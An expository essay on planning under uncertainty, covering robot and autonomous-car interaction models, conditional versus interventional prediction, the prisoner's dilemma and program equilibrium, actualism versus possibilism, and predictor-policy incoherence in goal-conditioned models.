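The comparison has to use plans that the planner itself selected. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, explain why accuracy on recorded data is a poor substitute. A planner searches for actions with a low predicted cost, so it is drawn to any place where the model underestimates the cost, often in situations that the recordings never covered. Let D̂(u) be the predicted cost of plan u, D(u) its true cost, and g the largest gap between the two over all the plans considered. If the planner picks û and the best plan is u*,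 then:

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The planner therefore loses at most twice the largest gap. In their experiments, the model's error in predicting recorded data was nearly unrelated to how often the planner succeeded. You et al. conclude that only underestimated costs do damage, but their inequalities also allow for damage when the model overestimates the cost of the best plan and the planner rejects it. Comparing predictions with results will not catch this error, because the agent never tries the better plan. If a planner always predicts 4, buys tool B and gets 4, it passes the check perfectly even though it misses the 6.

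To see how much of a success was luck, the reviewer runs the same plan repeatedly, lets chance vary, and averages the results. Röger and Keller (2018) point out in *F5. Determinization* that this average approaches the plan's true expected value as the number of runs grows. If the planner normally revises its plan during execution, the reviewer should keep fixed the rule for revising it, not the individual actions.

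The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failure is. If staffed A goes unchecked 5% of the time, 30 runs have a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including no unchecked case. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a 1% failure rate, it takes about 300.

Replaying the actions from recorded successes is a good way to test whether a benchmark involves luck. If the same actions succeed every time, it doesn't, and a high score on it is no evidence about how the planner handles luck.

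Where the reviewer controls a simulator, changing the odds can identify the kind of mistake. Let q be the probability that the ice breaks. The direct path then takes 10 + 40q steps on average, so the 20-step detour is better once q passes 0.25. Different planners would leave the ice at different points:

| How the planner treats the ice | When it switches to the detour |
| --- | --- |
| Averages the time over possible futures | When q passes 0.25 |
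| Keeps only the likeliest outcome | When q passes 0.5 |
| Picks the best outcome | Only when the ice is certain to break |

A planner that scores the average outcome has no fixed threshold, because its choice depends on how the model represents a state halfway between crossing and falling. The reviewer should give a learned planner time to retrain after each change to the odds, since otherwise its choices will still reflect the old ones.

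Finally, the test set needs tasks with irreversible outcomes that a careful planner could avoid. Following the conditions that Little and Thiebaux set out, each task should have at least two routes to the goal, a real choice between them, and a higher risk of a dead end on the route that looks better. Running FF-Replan or a similar program is an easy way to screen the tasks, because if it does well, the tasks don't penalize reliance on luck enough. Each task should also have a version with the hazard switched off. A planner that succeeds there and fails with the hazard on is mishandling the risk. If it fails in both versions, as the planners did with the cube, the test doesn't show whether it relies on luck.

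## Modelling other people and systems that respond to you

The ice in those tests breaks at the same rate whatever the agent has planned. People, organisations and other programs are harder to plan around, because they may react to what the planner does. A planner can treat another actor's behaviour as fixed, as a response to its own actions, or as something it gets to choose. If a is the planner's act and s is what the other actor does, the three models compute:

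Fixed: maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Responsive: maxₐ Σₛ p(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

Chosen: maxₐ,ₛ u(a, s)

In the hospital example, the managers buy tool B (worth 4) under the fixed model, tool A with extra staffing (worth 6) under the responsive model, and tool A alone (worth 2) under the chosen model. The fixed model leaves out the managers' control over the other actor, and the chosen model overstates it. The responsive model is right in principle, but it depends on an estimate of how the other actor will respond. Researchers working on robots and self-driving cars have tried all three models.

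### Robots that freeze

Many robots predict where each pedestrian will walk and then look for a path that avoids them all. In a dense crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops, although a person could have walked through. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this in *Unfreezing the robot* and called it the freezing robot problem.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that even perfect predictions of where people will walk would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Many researchers had worked on more accurate predictions because each pedestrian's position becomes less certain the further ahead a robot predicts, until the possible positions together cover the whole floor. But a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk, and treats those paths as fixed, can still use only the space left over. Each additional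 person takes up some of that space, so in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains. People walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour even if they would gladly have let it through. In one cafeteria trial, a robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman considered two ways to build this into a planner. The first predicts what the crowd will do given the robot's path. He rejected it because he thought it amounted to assuming that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The second, which he adopted, treats the robot as one more walker. It finds the most probable combination of paths for everyone, and the robot follows its own part:

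(r*, h*) = arg max₍ᵣ,ₕ₎ P(r, h | observations so far)

Here r is the robot's path and h is everyone else's. Although the maximum ranges over other people's paths, as in the chosen model, it selects the most probable combination of paths rather than the one that suits the robot best. The robot also repeats the calculation as it moves. If a pedestrian doesn't make room, her observed movements eventually outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes round her.

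Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. It was good enough here to assume that people would cooperate, partly because a slow indoor robot has much more time than a car merging at speed to find out that the assumption was wrong.

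### Making the other driver slow down

Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted other drivers' paths and stayed out of the way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead gave the car a model of how a driver responds. They estimated from human driving what drivers value, and assumed that the driver does the best she can for herself given what the car does. Write u_R for the car's planned sequence of controls, u_H for the driver's, and R_R and R_H for what each of them values:

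u_H*(u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(u_R, u_H)

The car then picks the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

A planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, whereas the planner that Sadigh and colleagues built merges in front because it predicts that she will brake. Their planner also blocked two lanes to get a driver to use a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other car to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, and a user study suggested that they do change how people drive. A later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), allowed for drivers who don't always choose their best response. The car could also act to find out how a particular person drives, for example by inching forward at an intersection.

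The car does influence the driver, so a planner that uses this influence is not overstating its control. But the formula makes the driver's response depend on the car's whole planned sequence of actions, as if she could see all of it beforehand. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter on this research, describes the model as a two-player leader–follower game. A real driver sees only what the car has done so far, so she may brake later than the model predicts or not brake at all.

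### Learning the response from recorded traffic

Developers can also train a model on recordings to predict how others respond. In conditional behaviour prediction, a model receives the path one car will take and predicts what the vehicles around it will do. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) found that including this path reduced prediction error by about 10%. A planner can use such a model to compare its options. The planner in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) generates 10 to 30 candidate paths, predicts how others would move given each, and scores the results.

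In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) objected that some of the gain in accuracy comes from information that will mislead a planner. Drivers in recorded traffic react to each other. Someone who speeds into a junction has often just seen the other car slow down, so her speed is evidence that the other driver gave way. If a robot car speeds in because its planner selected that path, its speed is not evidence that the other driver will give way. The planner has conditioned on the car's path when it should have treated the path as an intervention.

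They demonstrated the difference by simulating two cars approaching a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres away, the human's at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. The simulated drivers give way to whichever car would get there sooner at its current speed, which at first is the human's. The robot then accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. It would reach the crossing after about 1.75 seconds, and the human would reach it after about 1.88 if she held her speed.

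Let hₜ and rₜ be the positions and speeds of the human's car and the robot's car at time t. The two ways to predict the human are:

P(h₁, …, h_T | do(r₁, …, r_T)) = Πₜ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

P(h₁, …, h_T | r₁, …, r_T) ∝ Πₜ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) · P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The last factor in the second line is the probability that a human in the robot's place would have driven that way. This probability is high when the other driver yields and low otherwise, so conditioning gives most of the weight to futures where she yields. The calculation predicted that she would always yield and the cars would never collide. When Tang and colleagues ran the robot's plan in 10,000 simulated trials, she sometimes didn't yield, and when she did, she started braking much later than predicted.

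### A test for models that look ahead

The first formula implies that what the human does in the first two seconds can't depend on what the robot will do in the fifth second. Researchers can check whether a model respects this without putting a car on the road. If its prediction for those two seconds improves when they give it the robot's later path, the model is using evidence that no real driver would have.

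Tang and colleagues ran this check on Trajectron++, a leading prediction model at the time, with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded traffic. They split six seconds of the car's future path into three equal parts. They then measured how much each part reduced the error in predicting other road users over the first two seconds. Because the parts overlap in what they reveal, they used Shapley values, which average the benefit of adding one part over every combination of the other parts. They also tested a version in which they had blocked the channel that let the later path influence early predictions. These are the average reductions in the error of the final predicted position, in metres:

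| Part of the car's future path | Original model | Channel blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds 0 to 2 | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| Seconds 2 to 4 | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| Seconds 4 to 6 | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

About 40% of the original model's total benefit came from movements that had not happened yet. The effect averaged only about a centimetre for each of the later parts, though it varied a lot between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect it to matter mainly in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic. They did not test whether it causes accidents.

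Ordinary accuracy scores would favour the faulty model. Compared with a model that isn't given the car's path, the faulty model improved the likelihood score (how much probability the model gives to what happened) by 13.4%, and the corrected version improved it by only 4.8%. The two were about equal on the distance between predicted and actual positions. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks admit only models for which the later parts of the path contribute almost nothing. They call this a minimum requirement, because a planner may still query the model about manoeuvres unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions could be badly wrong for other reasons.

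### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly avoid the problem by predicting one moment at a time. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) puts the automated car into a traffic simulation where a learned model drives every other vehicle. At each step the automated car moves along its plan, and the others react to where it is now. This works only if the simulated drivers are realistic. After ten seconds, 0.65% of them had crashed, compared with 10.6% of drivers trained simply to copy recorded actions. The study covers only prediction and leaves the planner to future work.

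Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, built a complete planner, which works in four steps:

1. It derives five different manoeuvres from the map, such as staying in lane or changing lanes early.
2. For each one, a traffic model predicts how the surrounding vehicles will react.
3. It adjusts each manoeuvre to score better against that predicted reaction, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
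4. It drives the manoeuvre with the best score.

In the second step, the traffic model generates the next movement of every vehicle, and the program replaces the car's own movement with the planned one before continuing. Distelzweig and colleagues call this "exact conditioning", but it is an intervention in the sense that matters to Tang and colleagues, because the other vehicles react only to what the car has already done and the probability of the car's own movements does not affect the prediction.

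The third step includes the penalty because each predicted reaction belongs to one manoeuvre. If the planner changes the manoeuvre a lot but keeps the reaction, it relies on other drivers responding to something it no longer plans to do. Without the penalty, the car made more progress (4 points more on a set of hard scenarios), but its score for keeping a safe time gap fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 on a set of lane changes. The lane-change set has only 30 scenarios, so the 6.7-point drop is equivalent to two scenarios.

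Distelzweig and colleagues also ran the same planner with different forecasts of the other vehicles, in simulations where those vehicles react to the car. These are the overall scores out of 100:

| Forecast of the other vehicles | Hard scenarios | Lane changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, and responds to the car's plan | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned, and ignores the car's plan | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Everyone keeps their current speed | 84.1 | 85.3 |

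The responsive forecast made no difference in the hard scenarios and helped by about four points in the lane changes, where the car can get in only if another driver lets it. For much ordinary driving, a fixed model is good enough. Distelzweig and colleagues note that before their work, the strongest planners on this benchmark that reasoned about other vehicles used constant-speed forecasts. They also mention planners that solve for every vehicle's path together, which assumes that all the drivers share one objective. Such a planner can work when everyone wants traffic to flow, but it cannot represent a driver who would rather not let the car in.

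### The prisoner's dilemma

The car can at least watch the other driver and adjust. In many plans the parties decide separately, and neither learns the other's choice until it is too late to react. Suppose that two hospitals use tool A, and each must decide whether to share its reports of the tool's mistakes. Sharing costs staff time and embarrassment, and it mainly benefits the other hospital. The values to the first hospital are:

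| | Other hospital shares | Other hospital withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 3 | 0 |
| Withhold | 5 | 1 |

The other hospital faces the same table, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each hospital does better by withholding, by 2 if the other shares and by 1 if it doesn't, yet both would prefer the 3 each they get if both share to the 1 each they get if both withhold. Mutual withholding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither hospital could gain by changing its choice alone.

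"Both hospitals share" is a cell of this table, but the first hospital can choose only a row. It can guarantee itself at least 1 by withholding, but it can't guarantee 3. A plan that lists mutual sharing as a decision treats the second hospital's action as something the first can choose. If the first hospital follows that plan and the second withholds, the first gets 0.

One argument is meant to avoid this. The managers of the two hospitals have the same training and information and are looking at the same table, so they will reach the same conclusion. Only two results are then possible, 3 for each or 1 for each. Since 3 is better, a rational manager shares.

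The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the "fallacy of the twins". Even if the two managers will choose alike, a manager who wants to know whether sharing is her best choice has to ask what would happen if she chose differently, and nothing in the game makes the other hospital change when she does. If some mechanism did tie the choices together, the hospitals would be playing a different game, with a single decision between 3 and 1. The fallacy is to apply the right answer for that game to the prisoner's dilemma.

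### Correlated choices

The argument has a more careful version, which doesn't claim that anyone chooses for both. Evidential decision theory, the family to which Richard Jeffrey's theory belongs, rates an act by the results to expect on learning that one has performed it. Let m be the probability that the other hospital's choice matches one's own. Then:

Share: 3m + 0 · (1 − m) = 3m

Withhold: 1 · m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

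Sharing is at least as good when 3m ≥ 5 − 4m, so m must be at least 5/7, or about 71%. The twins don't have to be perfect copies, and m could be a measured value.

This calculation assumes that the other hospital is as likely to match a choice to withhold as a choice to share. Let x be the probability that it shares if the first hospital shares, and y the probability that it shares if the first withholds. Sharing then has at least as high an expected value as withholding only if 3x ≥ 1 + 4y. Suppose the other hospital shares 80% of the time regardless. A manager who looked only at hospitals that had shared would find that the other hospital also shared in 80% of cases, which is above the 5/7 threshold. But with x and y both at 0.8, the expected value of sharing is 2.4 and that of withholding is 4.2. To use the evidential argument, the manager also needs records of what happened to hospitals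 that withheld.

Causal decision theorists reject the argument even when the correlation is real. They judge an act by what it causes, and the other hospital's decision is either already settled or being made beyond the manager's influence. Sharing is evidence that the other hospital shares too, but it doesn't cause the other hospital to share. The probability q that the other hospital shares is therefore the same whichever row the manager picks. Sharing is worth 3q and withholding is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so withholding is better by 1 + q, whatever q is.

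Evidential and causal theorists still disagree about whether to share with a near-twin. Evidential theorists argue that people who share with their near-twins end up with more than those who withhold. Causal theorists reply that, given what the twin did, each person who shared would have had 5 instead of 3 by withholding.

Causal and evidential theorists should agree about the merging car, even though it resembles the twins case. In the recordings, speed correlated with yielding because drivers sped up after seeing someone yield. That correlation disappears once a planner sets the speed on some other basis, so even an evidential theorist who knows how the car works would not expect the other driver to yield. In the twins case, the correlation may survive because the two managers deliberate in similar ways. A planner who relies on correlated choice therefore has to show that the correlation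 still holds for choices made by her current method. Two copies of the same program given the same input probably meet that standard, but two management teams with similar training probably don't, since a team that has read the twins argument may reason differently from one that hasn't.

### Commitments that depend on each other

Hospitals that can bind themselves don't have to settle that dispute. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, showed how in a 2004 paper called *Program Equilibrium*. Each player hands in a computer program that will choose on its behalf, and each program can read the text of the other before it chooses. One possible program shares if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise withholds. Call it Match. The first hospital's table becomes:

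| | Other always shares | Other always withholds | Other hands in Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always share | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always withhold | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If both managers hand in Match, both get 3. Neither can gain by switching to another program, because its text would differ, so the other side's Match would withhold and the switcher would get at most 1. This makes mutual sharing an equilibrium without assuming that the managers are alike. A causal theorist can accept this result, because the program each side hands in affects what the other's program does.

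Neither hospital alone can choose the outcome in which both share, even with Match available. In the original game, a hospital could share and risk getting 0, or withhold and give up any chance of 3. Match adds an option that can yield 3 and never yields less than 1. A contract that takes effect only once both sides have signed adds the same kind of option, provided a court would enforce it.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. These combinations include very unequal ones and the original one in which both withhold, so the ability to commit doesn't ensure a good result by itself. Each side also needs to know that the text it reads is the program that will run. Match is brittle too, because two programs that differ by a comma will withhold from each other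 even if they would otherwise behave identically. A plan that relies on conditional commitments should specify the mechanism that makes them binding and how each side will verify the other's.

### When others respond to a policy

Other actors may also respond to what they know about a planner's general behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose its developers pick a style at random each morning and compare the results. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving will probably look better. The developers then deploy careful cars everywhere. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit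 disappears. The paper cites reports that people already bully timid autonomous cars.

The experiment measured the effect of each act correctly. It missed the effect of the policy, because the other drivers never had a chance to learn it. Bell and colleagues represent such cases with a Newcomblike decision process, which is a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a player whose choice someone has predicted. They suggest that their version of the puzzle can also stand for the timid car. Let x be the probability that the car holds its ground when someone tries to cut in:

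| Action | Others expect it to hold its ground (probability x) | Others expect it to give way (1 − x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold its ground | 10 | 0 |
| Give way | 15 | 5 |

In any single encounter, giving way is better by 5. But the average value of the policy is:

x · 10x + (1 − x) · (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

A car that always holds its ground averages 10, and a car that always gives way averages 5. (The numbers come from the puzzle, not from traffic, and real collisions could easily reverse them.)

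Many learning algorithms will end up with the 5. Q-learning and its relatives shift towards whichever action they estimate to be better under the current policy. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such an algorithm settles on must be "ratifiable", which means that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. The proof assumes that the algorithm's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate. Always giving way is the only ratifiable policy in this table. In other problems, an algorithm may never settle on a policy. For example, if a pursuer predicts which of two cities the agent will flee to, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An algorithm that almost always picks the action with the highest estimate can't settle on that policy.

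The result also applies to the twins. Suppose that two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, each sharing with probability c. Each copy earns on average:

3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c²

Each copy's expected payoff rises from 1 when the copies never share to 3 when they always do. But whatever the probability c that a copy shares, withholding looks better than sharing by 1 + c, so if a value-based learner settles on a policy, it will be never sharing. Bell and colleagues show that in any symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it.

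Unlike either copy, a developer who writes the program for both copies sets c for both at once. "Both share" is therefore one of her options, and the chosen model is correct for her.

Anyone who tests a policy should therefore give other people time to learn it. For the careful car, that means using one driving style for every car in a town until local drivers adapt, then comparing results between towns instead of between days. This costs far more than switching styles each morning, and is worth the money only where others can observe the policy and have a reason to adjust to it.

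## Handling your own later choices in a plan

A town-wide trial of careful cars also depends on the developers, who have to keep to one driving style for months even if the early results look bad. Most plans include steps like this that the planner is supposed to carry out later. A decision made today may not settle these steps, even though they look like options because nobody else will decide them. The planner overstates her control if she counts on a step and then skips it, and underestimates it if she rules out a step she could have settled today.

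### Professor Procrastinate

An editor asks a professor to review a book. The best result is that he accepts and writes the review, because he would do it better than anyone else. If he declines, someone else will write a weaker one. The worst result is that he accepts and never writes it, because then there will be no review. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this case famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version, published in 1978, to Holly Smith.

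Possibilists think an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Accepting belongs to that series, so they think the professor should accept. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each act, so they think he should decline. Both sides agree that he can write the review, but they disagree about whether "accept and write" is one of the options that determine what he should do now.

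The main objection to possibilism is that following it can produce the worst result available. The professor accepts, as possibilism requires, and the book goes unreviewed. He would be required to accept even if someone would die because the review was never written. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if he is not going to write it. For someone making a plan, this reply concedes most of the actualists' point, because the plan has to work given what the planner will actually do.

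A friend who knows the professor well should probably tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, can accept this because he thinks the best advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since they can escape an obligation by being disposed to behave badly. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who could kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will in fact kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill no one else. A simple actualist has to conclude that he ought to kill one person today.

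Jackson and Pargetter reply that the verdict depends on which options one compares. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which they distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set of options. If the choice is between killing one person today and killing nobody today, the murderer ought to kill one. If the choice is among complete courses of action for both days, he ought to kill nobody. He can't do both, but he can avoid violating either obligation by killing nobody on either day. Sparing people today would then not lead to ten deaths, so he would not have been obliged to kill anyone. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their version of this argument for the professor. Critics still object that conflicting verdicts give poor guidance unless the theory ranks them.

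### What a decision today can settle

A third group of philosophers, the securitists, count a later act as an option only if the agent can settle it now. Smith moved towards this view in 1978. She had come to think it pointless to prescribe a later act if no intention the agent could form now would lead to it.

Securitists distinguish two versions of the professor's case. In the first, he will not write the review whatever he decides today, so he ought to decline. In the second, he would fail to write it only because he would accept without intending to write. If he sincerely decided today to accept and write, he would do both, so he ought to accept and write. Simple actualism implies that he ought to decline in both versions, because in both he would not write the review if he accepted. The securitists' criterion is close to Schwarz's test, under which an act is an option if some decision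 open to the agent would bring it about.

Douglas Portmore, in *What Are Our Options?*, calls such acts "scrupulously securable" and requires that the agent be able to settle them without irrational attitudes. If you can ensure a healthy dinner at six only by convincing yourself at two that your life depends on it, the healthy dinner is not an option at two. The agent doesn't have to foresee every step, though. A doctoral student cannot yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't come across, but earning the doctorate may already be securable.

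Hedden, who limits a person's options to the decisions she can make now, also advises the professor to decline if he believes he would not write. The professor may not be able to decide to accept and write if he believes he won't follow through. Gregory Kavka illustrated this limit with a puzzle about someone who will get a large sum if she decides now to drink a mild toxin later, whether or not she then drinks it. She expects to change her mind before drinking it, so it seems she cannot make the decision.

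Critics can object that this view also excuses the professor for being weak-willed. Hedden replies that the professor may be right to decline and still be open to criticism. If he really is weak-willed, that may itself be a failing. If he has reformed but misjudges what he would do now because of his past conduct, the fault lies with his past self. If he believes without good evidence that he would put the review off, his belief is unreasonable. This last criticism matters most for planning, because an agent needs evidence to predict its own failure as much as to predict its success.

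Jacob Ross found a different problem. Suppose that kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character, and that even the best intention she can form today will lead her to kill one person five years from now. When the day comes, she will still be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's account, the killing is permissible as of today but forbidden on the day. Securitists can answer that nothing she does today would secure the better result. In practice, the conflict gives a planner reason to reconsider each step when it falls due, even if the plan assumed that the planner would skip this.

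### Uncertainty about your own decisions

The professor knows that he won't write the review, but most planners are less sure about themselves. It is often hard to tell whether uncertainty about one's own future acts is what Hansson calls agentive (not yet decided) or epistemic (not known). For example, someone may wonder whether they can open a box of chocolates and take just one, or whether they will get home early and sober enough to finish their work if they join friends at the pub.

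According to Hansson, someone in full control of her later acts can treat the whole series as a single decision, choosing the best plan and then following it. If she lacks that control, she should forecast her later acts, with probabilities if she has them, and choose the first step based on that forecast.

In one of his examples, a woman decides to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a 12-month membership. It is cheaper than paying per visit if she keeps going, but a waste of money if she doesn't. A consumer adviser has written that most beginners don't keep to their plans. But buying the membership might help her keep to hers, so a forecast of whether she will keep going has to allow for the effect of the purchase.

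Sometimes it is better to forecast your later choices, and sometimes it is better to treat them as yours to decide. Suppose a secret agent resolves never to talk under torture, and so volunteers for a mission on which the enemy may well capture her, although she knows more secrets than the other candidates. She would have done better to forecast how she would behave under torture. Now suppose a woman who wants to be faithful to her partner is drinking in a bar with another man, and tells herself that she can't control herself in such situations and it is pointless to try. She would have done better to treat being faithful as her decision.

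An outsider must always forecast what the agent will do, but may still encourage the agent to treat it as a decision. Hansson describes how doctors tell a smoker that he can quit if he tries hard. If he fails, they discuss how to change his circumstances rather than telling him that success was entirely up to him. Hansson doubts that people can easily switch between these views of their own actions, because it is hard to believe something just because believing it would be useful. A written plan makes this easier, since it can set a target of two visits a week but budget for one.

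### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling a plan the chooser will later be tempted to drop. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best today and doesn't ask whether she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best first step given that prediction. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if by then she would prefer something else.

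Suppose the hospital must order its triage tool today, but the tool will not go live until next year, and any extra staff would be paid from next year's budget. Money will be tight by then, so the managers will count each unit of staffing cost as 2.5. Tool A with extra staffing is worth 9 before its staffing cost of 3, so next year they will value it at 9 − 2.5 × 3 = 1.5.

| Course of action | Value by today's standards | Value by next year's standards |
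| --- | --- | --- |
| Order A, then hire the extra staff | 6 | 1.5 |
| Order A, then don't hire | 2 | 2 |
| Order B | 4 | 4 |

Judged by the manager's standards today, the three approaches rank in the same order as in the professor's case. Naive managers order A, intending to hire, but don't hire next year and end up with 2. Sophisticated managers foresee this, so they order B and get 4. Resolute managers order A and hire, so they get 6.

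Philosophers dispute whether resolute choice is rational. Its defenders, notably Edward McClennen, argue that an agent who can stick to her plans does better than one who has to plan around her own changes of mind. Critics reply that next year's managers have no reason to follow standards they no longer hold. In this tree the critics have a good case, since by next year's standards the resolute course is the worst of the three.

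The hospital can choose its order without settling that dispute if it estimates the probability, r, that the managers will hire when the time comes. By today's standards, ordering A is worth 6r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 4r, which beats B if r is above 0.5. Naive managers in effect assume that r is 1, and the sophisticated managers in this example assume that it is 0. A hospital whose managers have kept most of their past hiring plans should use a figure in between.

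### The three-cards game

A planner can also be too pessimistic about its own later moves, and some machine-learning systems make this mistake because of how they choose actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this mistake predictor-policy incoherence and illustrates it with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

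Suppose that developers train a model on games by players who choose at random, and then use it to play by having it predict what a winning player would do next. A random player who opens with a diamond has a ¼ chance of choosing two more. By Bayes' rule:

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

The model therefore opens with a heart, the wrong card, two times in three. If it opened with a diamond, it would always play two more, because every winner in the recordings who opened that way did so. It wins ⅔ of its games, but would win all of them if it always opened with a diamond.

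As in the gambling game, the model predicts the recorded players correctly, and the mistake is using those predictions to choose a first move that someone else will follow up. The first card is treated as evidence about who is playing, whereas in self-delusion the model's action is treated as evidence about a hidden fact. Most players who open with a diamond go on to lose. In effect, the model is a sophisticated chooser that wrongly forecasts its own behaviour, so it overlooks control that it has.

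### Why retraining helps

Developers can correct the forecast by recording the model's own games, retraining it on them and again having it predict a winner's moves. In the first set of recordings, the model opens with a diamond ⅓ of the time and always wins from there. It opens with a heart ⅔ of the time and wins half of those games. Each opening therefore accounts for the same number of wins, and the retrained model chooses them equally often. Further rounds continue the improvement:

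| Rounds of retraining | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with a fixed number of moves, finitely many states and actions, and a win or loss at the end. The proof works backwards from the last move. With one move left, there are no later moves to misjudge, and each round multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of winning. After k rounds:

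πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(win | a)ᵏ

Here π₀ is the original policy. If one action wins more often than another, the ratio between their probabilities grows without limit, so the probability of the worse action approaches zero. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the recordings show how good the second-to-last move is when good play follows it, so the same argument applies to that move, and then to each earlier move back to the first. The proof requires π₀ to give every action a nonzero probability. If no recorded player had ever opened with a diamond, retraining would never introduce that opening.

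Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on noughts and crosses with a small Decision Transformer of 2.68 million parameters. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games, in which it always went first. The scores below count a win as 1 and a draw as ½. They measured incoherence as the gap between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions when conditioned on winning.

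| | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Retraining clearly improved the model's play, but the improvement may not have come from removing the incoherence, which fell in the first round and rose again in the second. The theorem guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Retraining may also have helped by showing the model how often a random opponent makes each move, which it could not learn from a list of all possible games.

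### Results since 2024

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) extends the theory by proving that no round of retraining lowers the average return. It also shows that when each action has only one possible result, retraining has the same effect as making the original condition stricter. In the three-cards game, two rounds of conditioning produce the same policy as conditioning the original model on cards that would win twice in a row. Three diamonds would certainly win twice, but a heart opening would do so only a quarter of the time. This difference offsets the random players' low chance of completing the three diamonds.

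They also ran calculations on 140 small, randomly chosen environments. As they repeated the conditioning, returns rose and incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98 within each environment. They suggest developers could monitor incoherence during training. Incoherence tended to be higher where the best action for someone who will play randomly afterwards differs from the best action for an expert, but that correlation was only about 0.4. The largest environment had 122 states. The equivalence with a stricter condition can fail when actions have uncertain results.

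Neither paper tested a large language model. Developers routinely train language models on the models' own outputs, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Douglas and colleagues expect this to reduce the mistake. They also suggest that developers could deliberately leave the mistake in place to limit what a powerful model can do.
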